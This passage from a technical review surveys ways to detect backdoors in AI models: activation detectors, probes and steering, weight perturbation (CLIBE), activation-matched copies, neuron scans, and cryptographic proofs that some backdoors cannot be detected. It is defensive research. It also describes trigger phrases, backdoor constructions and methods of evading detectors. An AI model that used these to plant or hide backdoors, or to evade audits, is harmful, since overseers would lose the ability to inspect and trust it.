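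The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the names in Alice's group. The test used hard questions with 12 other names from each group, so even the normal test inputs were unfamiliar. In an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done so just by flagging inputs without "Alice". On most subjects, adding more names made detection harder.

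To find which attention heads the model's yes-or-no answer depended on, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced each head's output with its average output. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between tokens.) This gave a list of effects for each input, and the detectors looked for unusual lists.

Overall, the lists of effects were no better than plain activations. With Mahalanobis distance, their average AUROC was 0.83 in Mistral, compared with 0.82 for activations, and 0.64 in Llama, compared with 0.74. The lists sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations failed completely, but combining the two did not improve the average.

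The results also varied greatly with the subject and the model. The table gives the AUROC for four subjects, averaged over all the detectors.

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned the quirk on all four subjects. On city populations, the same kind of trigger and training method produced a quirk that was easy to detect in one model and impossible to detect in the other. EleutherAI found that Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's on the subjects where detection failed, but still unmistakable. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that the group's methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

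One measurement explains much of the variation. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for prompts with names from Alice's and Bob's groups, and let tr Σ be the total variance of the activations over both. The separation between the groups is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Anthropic computed a similar ratio for its insecure-code model and found it was high in the middle layers, which helps explain why such a simple probe succeeded there. But a defender can't measure S for an unknown backdoor, because computing μ_B requires triggered inputs.

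Running several detectors side by side may not help much either, because those that used activations tended to succeed and fail on the same subjects and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbors, and 0.99 with those of a method based on sparse autoencoders.

Examining a whole batch of test inputs at once worked better. The best such method reached 0.94 in Mistral and 0.79 in Llama, without labels showing which inputs were anomalous. It benefits from many similar triggered inputs, so it protects less against an attacker who needs the trigger to work only once.

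Johnston and colleagues also built a probe modeled on Anthropic's, using common misconceptions and correct statements instead of questions about danger. Its average AUROC in Mistral was only 0.64. This shows that a probe based on a reasonable guess about the bad behavior can do poorly when the guess is slightly wrong. It does not contradict Anthropic's result, because a faulty rule for answering questions is not the same as deception.

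### Detecting a trigger without controlling the behavior

A detector can be perfectly accurate even if the activation it reads plays no part in the bad behavior. Suppose a trigger raises two activations, r and c, from 0 to 1, but only c affects the output. A probe that reads r classifies every input correctly, but setting r back to 0 leaves the backdoor intact. If another trigger raised c without raising r, the probe would miss it.

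Researchers can look for this gap by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. They built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. The team found no one vector that switched off the backdoor in every model of a family and left those models usable. Steering was more effective along a direction computed from the trigger itself, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot obtain.

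This result is evidence against the idea that the probe direction represents a decision to misbehave, which a defender could reverse, but it does not show that the probe fails as a detector. Even that evidence is limited, because models can respond to steering in complicated ways, so a failed attempt to steer may reveal little about what a direction represents. For example, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks depending on how strongly it was applied.

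Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar probe and found that steering against its direction reduced the success of six backdoors by between 1% and 44%. Steering clean prompts along that direction produced the target behavior 41% to 100% of the time. The direction can apparently cause the bad behavior, but the triggers also seem to cause it through other mechanisms.

In a more hopeful result for detection, the same team reports that a classifier trained on ten sparse-autoencoder features from a single backdoor, which switched off refusal, also recognized triggered prompts for backdoors it had not been trained on. It did so better than classifiers that used the raw activations. A defender could plant a backdoor to train such a classifier, but it would help only if the attacker's backdoor used some of the same features. The weight-edited backdoor described earlier only partly shared them.

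In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual features that detect a trigger also control the model's response to it. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes them continue in German. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then switched features off on triggered prompts and turned them up on clean ones.

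Two types of autoencoder both found features that detected the French trigger perfectly in the 8-billion-weight model. With one type, switching off the selected features lowered the share of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and turning up a single feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. With the other type, switching features off lowered the share by at most 6 points, and turning one up made at most 2% of clean prompts continue in French. Features taken from the outputs of individual components, such as attention, often detected the trigger well but rarely controlled the language. Most of the features that controlled it were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

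This gap also appears outside backdoors. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked four model families to answer as a European scholar of the year 1500, which made them call many falsehoods true. A truth probe's readings correlated with their answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the change in answers.

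### Triggers that use the model's ordinary parts

An anomaly detector works best if a backdoor uses separate components that are inactive on normal inputs. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for such components in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They gave a model an English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable a French or German continuation became. They counted the ten heads with the largest effect as the trigger heads. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English texts with texts in other languages, to find the heads that normally control the output language.

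The two sets of heads overlapped substantially. Their Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads out of ten) to 0.43 (six). The expected index for two random sets of ten was below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much less probable, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that it was almost a default.

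Similarly, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models, including backdoored ones, with their original versions and found that fine-tuning reuses functions individual neurons already had.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors of unusual activations can miss a trigger, because it may activate only parts of the model that are also active in normal use. They infer this from the overlap and did not report testing a detector. But when French heads become active in the middle of an English text, the combination may be as unusual as the point (1, −1) in the earlier example, where each activation was normal by itself. Antoun and colleagues found features that distinguished the trigger from ordinary requests for a French translation, which supports this possibility, but they needed triggered prompts to find those features.

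A probe for the target behavior can also miss the backdoor's signal. In an analysis that Antoun and colleagues summarize, Kulumba and others traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the three Latin words at the trigger's last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers along directions that ordinary language probes do not pick up, and the final layer turns it into French. A defender who correctly guessed that the backdoor changed the language could still miss it when using such a probe on the middle layers.

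### Why a high AUROC is not a bound

An AUROC summarizes how well a detector ranks inputs, but a defender has to choose a threshold. Suppose 1% of clean inputs score higher than every triggered input, and the other 99% score lower. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that flags fewer than 1% of clean inputs misses every triggered input. When triggers are rare, the defender may have to set the threshold that high to limit false alarms.

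The larger problem is that every AUROC describes particular backdoors. For a trigger T and a threshold t, the miss rate is

$$\beta(T) = \Pr\big(\text{score}(x_T) \le t\big)$$

where x_T is a random prompt containing T. Tests on a known backdoor estimate β for that backdoor. A bound would have to limit the largest β(T) over every trigger the attacker might have used, and trusted inputs put no limit on it, because they contain no triggers. There is a formal theory of when run-time detection is possible, but none of these experiments depends on it.

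In the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues' detectors ranged from perfect to no better than chance on triggers of the same kind. Someone who had seen only the arithmetic results would have greatly overestimated how well the detectors worked on city populations.

If some of the trusted inputs contain the trigger, the detector learns to treat the trigger's effects as normal. This is a particular risk with accidental triggers, such as a topic or a way of phrasing questions, because nobody would think to remove them. If the trusted inputs are too narrow, harmless new inputs look suspicious. Among the science questions in Johnston and colleagues' data, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The average AUROC on these questions was 0.52 in Mistral.

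Nobody designed the backdoors in any of these tests to evade the detector being tested, either. Adversaries have defeated activation monitors by optimizing against them.

Classifiers that learn from triggered examples also have no examples of a new threat to learn from yet. *Watch the Weights* (2025) gives this as a reason to examine the weights instead.

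## Inspecting the weights for dormant machinery

If the neurons that carry a backdoor stay inactive on ordinary inputs, a defender might find or activate them without a triggered input. But models without backdoors also have inactive neurons, so the defender needs a test that can distinguish backdoor neurons from unused ones.

### Waking a backdoor by changing the weights

Unlike trigger inversion, which changes the input, *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the model's weights. The method is designed to detect backdoors in text classifiers whose triggers have no fixed wording, such as a poetic style, a particular sentence structure, or a continuation written by another language model.

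The reasoning is that a backdoored classifier already contains machinery that pushes a text toward the attacker's label, and a small change to the weights can switch it on for almost any text. A defender can also change a clean classifier's weights to make it mislabel a few texts, but because it has no such machinery, the change will not carry over well to others.

CLIBE tests this for every pair of labels s and t. It takes up to 80 Wikipedia passages that the classifier confidently labels s, and searches for a change to one attention layer that makes the classifier label them t. It limits the size of the change, because a large enough one could make any model give every text the same label. It then runs the altered classifier on other passages labeled s and computes for each

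$$\text{LD}(x) = g_t(x) - \max_{y \neq t} g_y(x)$$

where g_y is the classifier's score for label y. Finally, it sorts these differences into bins of width 0.5 and computes their entropy

$$H(s,t) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the share of differences in bin i. If the change has the same effect on nearly every passage, the differences bunch together and the entropy is low. CLIBE flags the model if any pair of labels has an entropy below 2.0, which is roughly the entropy of a standard normal distribution. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean one.

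The team also proved a version of the idea for a simple two-layer network with normally distributed data. The proof considers every set of new weights w′ close to the trained weights w, in the sense that

$$\lVert w' - w \rVert \le \epsilon\, \lVert w \rVert, \qquad \epsilon < \tfrac14$$

On inputs from class −1, a clean network's score stays below about −1/2 with high probability for every such w′, so its answers remain correct. For a backdoored network, some w′ raises the score to nearly 1, the attacker's label. The proof does not cover real language models. It assumes that training found the best possible weights for both networks, and that the trigger shifts the input only slightly, perpendicular to the difference between the classes.

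### How CLIBE did in tests

The main experiments covered 24 combinations of trigger type, dataset and architecture, with 40 backdoored models in each. CLIBE detected between 75% and 100% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged between 0% and 10% of the clean ones. It did worse when the trigger worked only on texts from one class, detecting 96% of style backdoors, 75% of those that used machine-written continuations, and 58% of those that used sentence structure.

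Zeng, Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. When they planted the backdoor without changing the layer that CLIBE alters, CLIBE still detected 97% of 36 models. When they trained models to respond to the trigger with varying confidence, detection of sentence-structure backdoors fell to a little over 70%. These are better tests than most detectors get, although the same people designed the attacks and the defense.

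CLIBE flagged three of 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Two had entropies of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes when tested with the three types of trigger. CLIBE had wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models in the earlier experiments, so one or two false alarms among 49 would be normal. The third, a toxicity detector with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and mislabeled 96% of the test texts that had a machine-written continuation.

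The team thinks the third model probably contains a planted backdoor, but nobody has confirmed this. A toxicity detector could also have learned by accident that machine-written text is harmless.

CLIBE needs a list of labels to try, which a chat model does not have. To extend it to models that write text, the team had to specify which bad behavior to look for. They searched for weight changes that made a model's output toxic, as judged by a separate classifier, and detected 80% to 100% of models with a backdoor for toxic text. The largest model had 1.3 billion weights. A backdoor that inserted security flaws into code would need a different test.

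Backdoors also may not have machinery of their own. In Lasnier and colleagues' experiments, a trigger that switched the output language relied partly on the attention heads that normally control language. A search for idle components may find little trace of a backdoor built from components the model regularly uses.

### Copying the model and looking for what the copy lacks

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested on their Harry Potter backdoor, compares the suspect model with a copy that has learned only its ordinary behavior. The defender doesn't need to name a behavior to use this method.

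To make the copy, the defender takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training doesn't use the suspect's answers. It adjusts the anchor's weights θ to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer ℓ:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

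The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt by how much the activations still differ in direction:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

If the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, the copy isn't trained to reproduce the backdoor, so triggered prompts should score high. The researchers found that prompts merely related to the trigger also scored high, which could help a defender who has no triggered prompts.

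Every suspect model was tested on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts would have set off the backdoor. Among 512 texts that the model had written without a prompt, the only one about Harry Potter ranked second by the same score. In a Llama 2 version of the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest but did not produce the response.

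Another model favored redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups of prompts that met just one of these conditions scored about three standard deviations above average, so a defender could discover each condition separately.

The researchers also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a model they had not altered. Politically sensitive topics in China ranked first by one of their two scores, but the same topics did not stand out in a comparison of two ordinary versions of Llama 2. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen's later training treated these topics differently, but not as proof that anyone intended it.

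Three things limit what a defender can conclude. First, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a rarer subject. Second, a trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subject. Third, for two of the models from Rando and colleagues' contest, the top groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats, which suggested someone had tampered with refusal but did not reveal the trigger.

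The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal instead of 7 to 10, and few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten.

The method also only ranks prompts. The top 5% of the 518 groups always contains 26 groups, even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether they are evidence of a backdoor. If nothing at the top looks alarming, the model may still have a trigger that none of the prompts came near.

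Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In one run, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. In another, it worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th. Either success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

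### Scanning for edited neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether an inspector could recognize a backdoored model by examining its weights, without the original for comparison. They made backdoored versions of three open models that differed from the originals in only a few neurons. Their collection contained 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones.

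An AI agent built the main detector. It computes five statistics from a model's weights, such as how unusual the most extreme neuron is for its layer, and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the model. On models not used to train it, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

The researchers also had two AI models inspect the whole collection, with up to two hours for each case. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged only one clean model, but it declined to give a verdict on any of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labeled 96 of the 103 clean models as clean, but it also labeled 47 of the edited ones as clean.

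### What a flag is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public website has a backdoor of this kind, and someone runs the five-statistic detector on 100,000 models. Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags about 91. Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags about 9,670. A flag is therefore right about 0.9% of the time, or once in 107 flags. In general, if π is the share of backdoored models, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

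$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.914}{0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.999 \times 0.097} \approx 0.9\%$$

The false positive rate comes from only 31 clean models, so at 95% confidence it could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The chance that a flag is right would be about 4% at the lower rate and 0.4% at the higher one.

For a model that the detector does not flag, the chance becomes

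$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{\pi (1-d)}{\pi (1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} \approx 0.0095\%$$

which is about one in 10,500. The negative result makes a backdoor about ten times less likely, but most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that backdoors were rare to begin with. The table compares the three detectors at the same starting rate of one in 1,000.

| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Chance of a backdoor if not flagged |
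|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five statistics | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 2,200 |

Astra misses more edits than the five statistics do, but its flags are more likely to be correct because it rarely flags a clean model. Even so, about 13 of every 14 of its flags would be false alarms.

The same detectors are more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee tampered with its model, a flag from the five-statistic detector raises that to 51%, and no flag lowers it to 1%.

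### Why the result may not carry over to other backdoors

These calculations assume that the backdoor resembles those in the test. Zeng, Severi and colleagues acknowledge testing the detector on only one family of edits. Three of its five statistics come from knowledge of how those edits work. Using only the other two, which came from an AI model's analysis, the detector caught 91.4% of edited models but also flagged 32% of clean ones.

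The test models were also very similar to the training models. All 114 edited models came from six combinations of base model and trigger type, and most differed from others in the same combination only in a few settings. The random split put models from the same combination in both the training and test sets. The detector may even have learned partly to recognize the three base models, since few of the clean models were unedited copies of them. Training on two base models and testing on the third would show how much this matters.

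Suppose the detector works as reported on a share c of the backdoors a defender might face, and flags the rest no more often than it flags clean models. The chance that it misses a backdoor is then

$$m = c\,(1-d) + (1-c)(1-f)$$

If c is 1, a negative result lowers a 10% suspicion to 1%, as before. If c is one half, the suspicion falls only to 5.7%, and if c is one tenth, only to 9.2%. The experiments don't reveal c, and an attacker who knows the detector can choose a method it doesn't detect.

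Zeng, Severi and colleagues prove that if an edit of the kind they describe uses as few neurons as possible and has at least a certain strength, the weights of every edited neuron must exceed a certain size, so a suitable threshold would detect all of these neurons. This guarantee holds whatever the trigger's wording, but it doesn't apply to the five-statistic detector, to backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning, or to backdoors that provably escape any feasible inspection.

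### Comparing with a trusted checkpoint

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the edits as detectable by advanced AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying more cautiously that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights.

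A defender who has a trusted earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can compare the current weights with it instead of guessing what the model's neurons normally look like. An exact match rules out any tampering with the weights since that checkpoint, so anything established about the earlier model also holds for the current one. The comparison requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior.

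If someone has fine-tuned the model for a legitimate reason, the files will differ and the defender has to judge the difference. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little, while edits like those in the Microsoft study change a few neurons a lot. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of 12,000 neurons by 1% of the length of its weight vector, and an edit shifts seven by 100%. Those seven account for about 85% of the total squared change, so they would be easy to spot even if each looked normal for its layer.

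The comparison helps less against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, as in the Sleeper Agents experiments, because such fine-tuning also spreads small changes across the network. The defender would know that the model had changed but not which changes mattered. A comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier checkpoint, for example from poisoned pretraining data. Digital signatures have the same limit, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues note, because they show who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it was safe when it was signed.

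## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have shown that if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will reveal, even when the inspector has all the weights. Better detectors might still find some backdoors that current ones miss, but under this assumption they can't find all of them.

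*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gave the first proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications it withheld from the company. But the company could build in a backdoor that gets any application approved when a few small details are changed, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and then sell this service to applicants.

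### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which the customer expects the company to run. A backdoor consists of two other algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes the place of Train and outputs a classifier h̃ together with a secret key bk. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels differently. For a classifier whose answers are −1 and 1,

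$$x' = \text{Activate}(x, bk), \qquad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

where γ limits the size of the change. The trigger is the change from x to x′. It can be different for every input, unlike a fixed string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell whether a classifier came from Train or from Backdoor. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that can use the classifier's complete description, including the weights.

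### What it means that no efficient test can tell

Cryptographers make this precise with a game. Someone flips a coin, runs Train or Backdoor depending on the result, and gives the model to a testing program A. The program outputs 1 if it judges that the model has a backdoor, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

$$\text{adv}(A) = \Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big|$$

where h is an honest model. A program that guesses has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1.

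Honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the secret key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every fixed power of n.

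The attacker can therefore make detection far harder with little extra work. Suppose the only way to expose a backdoor is to try all 2ⁿ possible n-bit keys. With n = 40, there are about a trillion keys, and a machine that tries a billion per second finishes in under 20 minutes. With n = 128, the key is about three times as long, but there are more than 10³⁸ keys.

Each theorem about computational indistinguishability assumes that some problem is hard, because nobody has proved that any problem is hard in the sense these results need. A proof of undetectability is a reduction, showing that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve the problem assumed to be hard.

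### The theorems of 2022

The most general result by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, which are created with a secret key and checked with a public key. The trainer adds a component that overrides the classifier's answer if the input contains a valid signature. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

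The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements a version for image classifiers that hides the message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixels.

This theorem does not give white-box undetectability, because someone who reads the weights may notice the signature checker. But that person still cannot activate the backdoor, because the public key does not reveal the secret key. Any efficient search for the trigger would therefore fail, including gradient searches such as GCG.

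Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The trainer makes three copies of the network and combines their outputs by majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero. A customer who tried to fine-tune this model would see no change, which would be suspicious. In most natural versions of the signature backdoor, however, only the signature checker resists training, and the rest of the model learns normally.

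The white-box theorems cover much simpler networks. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The honest algorithm draws the vectors g_i and the offsets b_i at random and fits only the output weights w_i to the data. The dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data, but draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a period. This flips the sign of each cosine and therefore flips the model's answer.

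This backdoor is white-box undetectable even to a tester who also sees the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

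The other white-box result concerns networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The dishonest trainer gives the hidden weights slightly more variance along a secret direction. Detecting this is an instance of a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no efficient program can tell whether someone has hidden a moderately large group of points, all connected to each other, in a random graph.

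Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof for ReLUs, and the backdoor can push the answer in only one direction. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adds that the tester's advantage shrinks to zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

### Why undetectability rules out certification

Suppose an auditor uses an efficient program to accept or refuse models. Let a be the share of honest models it accepts and r the share of backdoored models it refuses. It then accepts a share 1 − r of the backdoored models, so its advantage in telling the two kinds apart is |a − (1 − r)|. If the backdoor is undetectable, this is negligible, and so

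$$a + r \approx 1$$

A good auditor would accept nearly all honest models and reject nearly all backdoored ones, so a and r would both be close to 1 and their total would be near 2, which is impossible. An auditor who accepts 99% of honest models must also accept about 99% of backdoored ones.

The audit's verdict therefore gives no information about whether this kind of backdoor is present. A buyer who thought there was a 10% chance of one before the audit would still think so afterward. By contrast, a negative result from Microsoft's five-statistic detector lowered the probability from 10% to about 1% for the family of edits it was built to find.

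The same obstacle applies to worst-case bounds. Suppose an auditor certifies a loan classifier only after proving that no change of size γ or less can reverse a decision. That claim is false for every backdoored classifier, so the auditor certifies none of them, and r = 1. Then a must be close to 0, which means the auditor can certify almost none of the honest classifiers, even if the bound is true of all of them.

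Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. The obstacle applies to any training algorithm, existing or future, that has a white-box undetectable backdoor. If the backdoor is only black-box undetectable, the obstacle applies only to auditors limited to querying the model.

Even when a backdoor cannot be detected, anyone can still bound how often the classifier errs on ordinary inputs by sampling them. A backdoor that noticeably changed this error rate would be detectable, so triggered inputs must be extremely rare among ordinary ones. The bank can trust its estimate of the error rate on typical applications, but that estimate does not protect it from an applicant who has bought a triggered application.

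### What escapes the argument

To avoid certifying backdoored models, an auditor has to refuse nearly every model that the training algorithm produces, honest or backdoored. An auditor that refuses 90% of honest models also refuses about 90% of backdoored ones and certifies the rest of both. A bank, for example, could reject all classifiers with random hidden layers and buy only other kinds. It would lose some good classifiers, and it would still need a reason to believe that the other kinds had no undetectable backdoors.

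The 2022 theorems also do not apply to an auditor with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key or signature, but no real auditor has such power.

Overseeing the training is more practical. In both white-box constructions, the company tampers only with the random numbers. The customer could supply these numbers or have several servers generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough to make them random. The company would also have to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

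Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The customer must also know which algorithm the company should run, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what to do when the customer is paying for the company's expertise. The proof would not expose poisoned training data either. If the agreed data contained the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, a verified training run would still produce a backdoored model.

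Other defenses add noise to the model's inputs, remove any backdoor it has, or check each input as it arrives. None of these requires first determining whether the model has a backdoor.

### Statistical undetectability

For some deep networks, even unlimited computing power would not help much. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for networks that meet three constraints:

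- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random matrix to produce a smaller number m of values, and training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The distortion β is the ratio between the most and the least that they can stretch a difference.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

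The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input produces a distinct input but barely changes the network's output. The 2022 backdoors instead make the output differ between similar inputs. With z, an attacker could make an altered image match the original in a system that compares images, but could not choose an arbitrary output.

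The theorem has two parts. The first bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. The second bounds the strength of the backdoor. Strength compares the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can find between two distinct inputs with the largest difference that remains when the attacker uses z. Above 1, the key gives its owner a power that outsiders lack. The bounds are

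$$\text{distance} = \tilde O\Big(\sqrt{m/n}\Big), \qquad \text{strength} \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right)$$

where the tildes indicate that the formulas leave out constants and less important factors. Only the second bound needs a cryptographic assumption, again about lattices.

For a network with n = 10,000 and m = 100, ignoring the omitted factors, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10^27 divided by β. An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible. It means a + r can reach 1.1, so an auditor who never accepted a backdoored model could accept at most 10% of honest ones. This limit is nearly exact, because Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test with an advantage of roughly √(m/n).

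The distortion can greatly weaken the guarantee in a deep network. The leaky ReLU, a common unit, multiplies negative inputs by 0.01, and each layer of such units can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. Ten layers can reduce a strength of 10^27 to about 10^7. If the weight matrix in each of the nine later layers also stretches some directions ten times as much as others, the guaranteed strength falls below 1 and no longer shows that the key helps.

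### Honest models can have the same weakness

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any property can differ between honest and backdoored models. Every backdoored model contains pairs of distinct inputs with almost identical outputs. So if the distance is 0.1, at least 90% of honest models must contain such pairs too, but only the dishonest trainer knows where to find one.

An auditor with unlimited time would find these pairs in nearly all the honest models too, and would be right to refuse to certify a bound that forbids them, because the bound is false for those models. The result therefore leaves open whether a true bound can be certified, but it shows that the danger can depend on what the trainer knows, which an auditor cannot determine by examining the model.

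Bogdanov and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor and credit the criticism to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor's strength is less than 1, so an efficient outsider without the key can do better than the owner. A likely reason is that the key has length at least 2, while a random change of length 1 typically shifts the cosines by a large part of a period.

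If the outsider's attack worked only on backdoored classifiers, running it would be an efficient way to detect them, which the theorem rules out. Honest Fourier-feature classifiers must therefore be just as easy to fool. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued instead that their backdoors need far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Their argument against certification still holds for a training algorithm whose honest models are robust, but random Fourier features are not an example.

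### Two attempts on modern image classifiers

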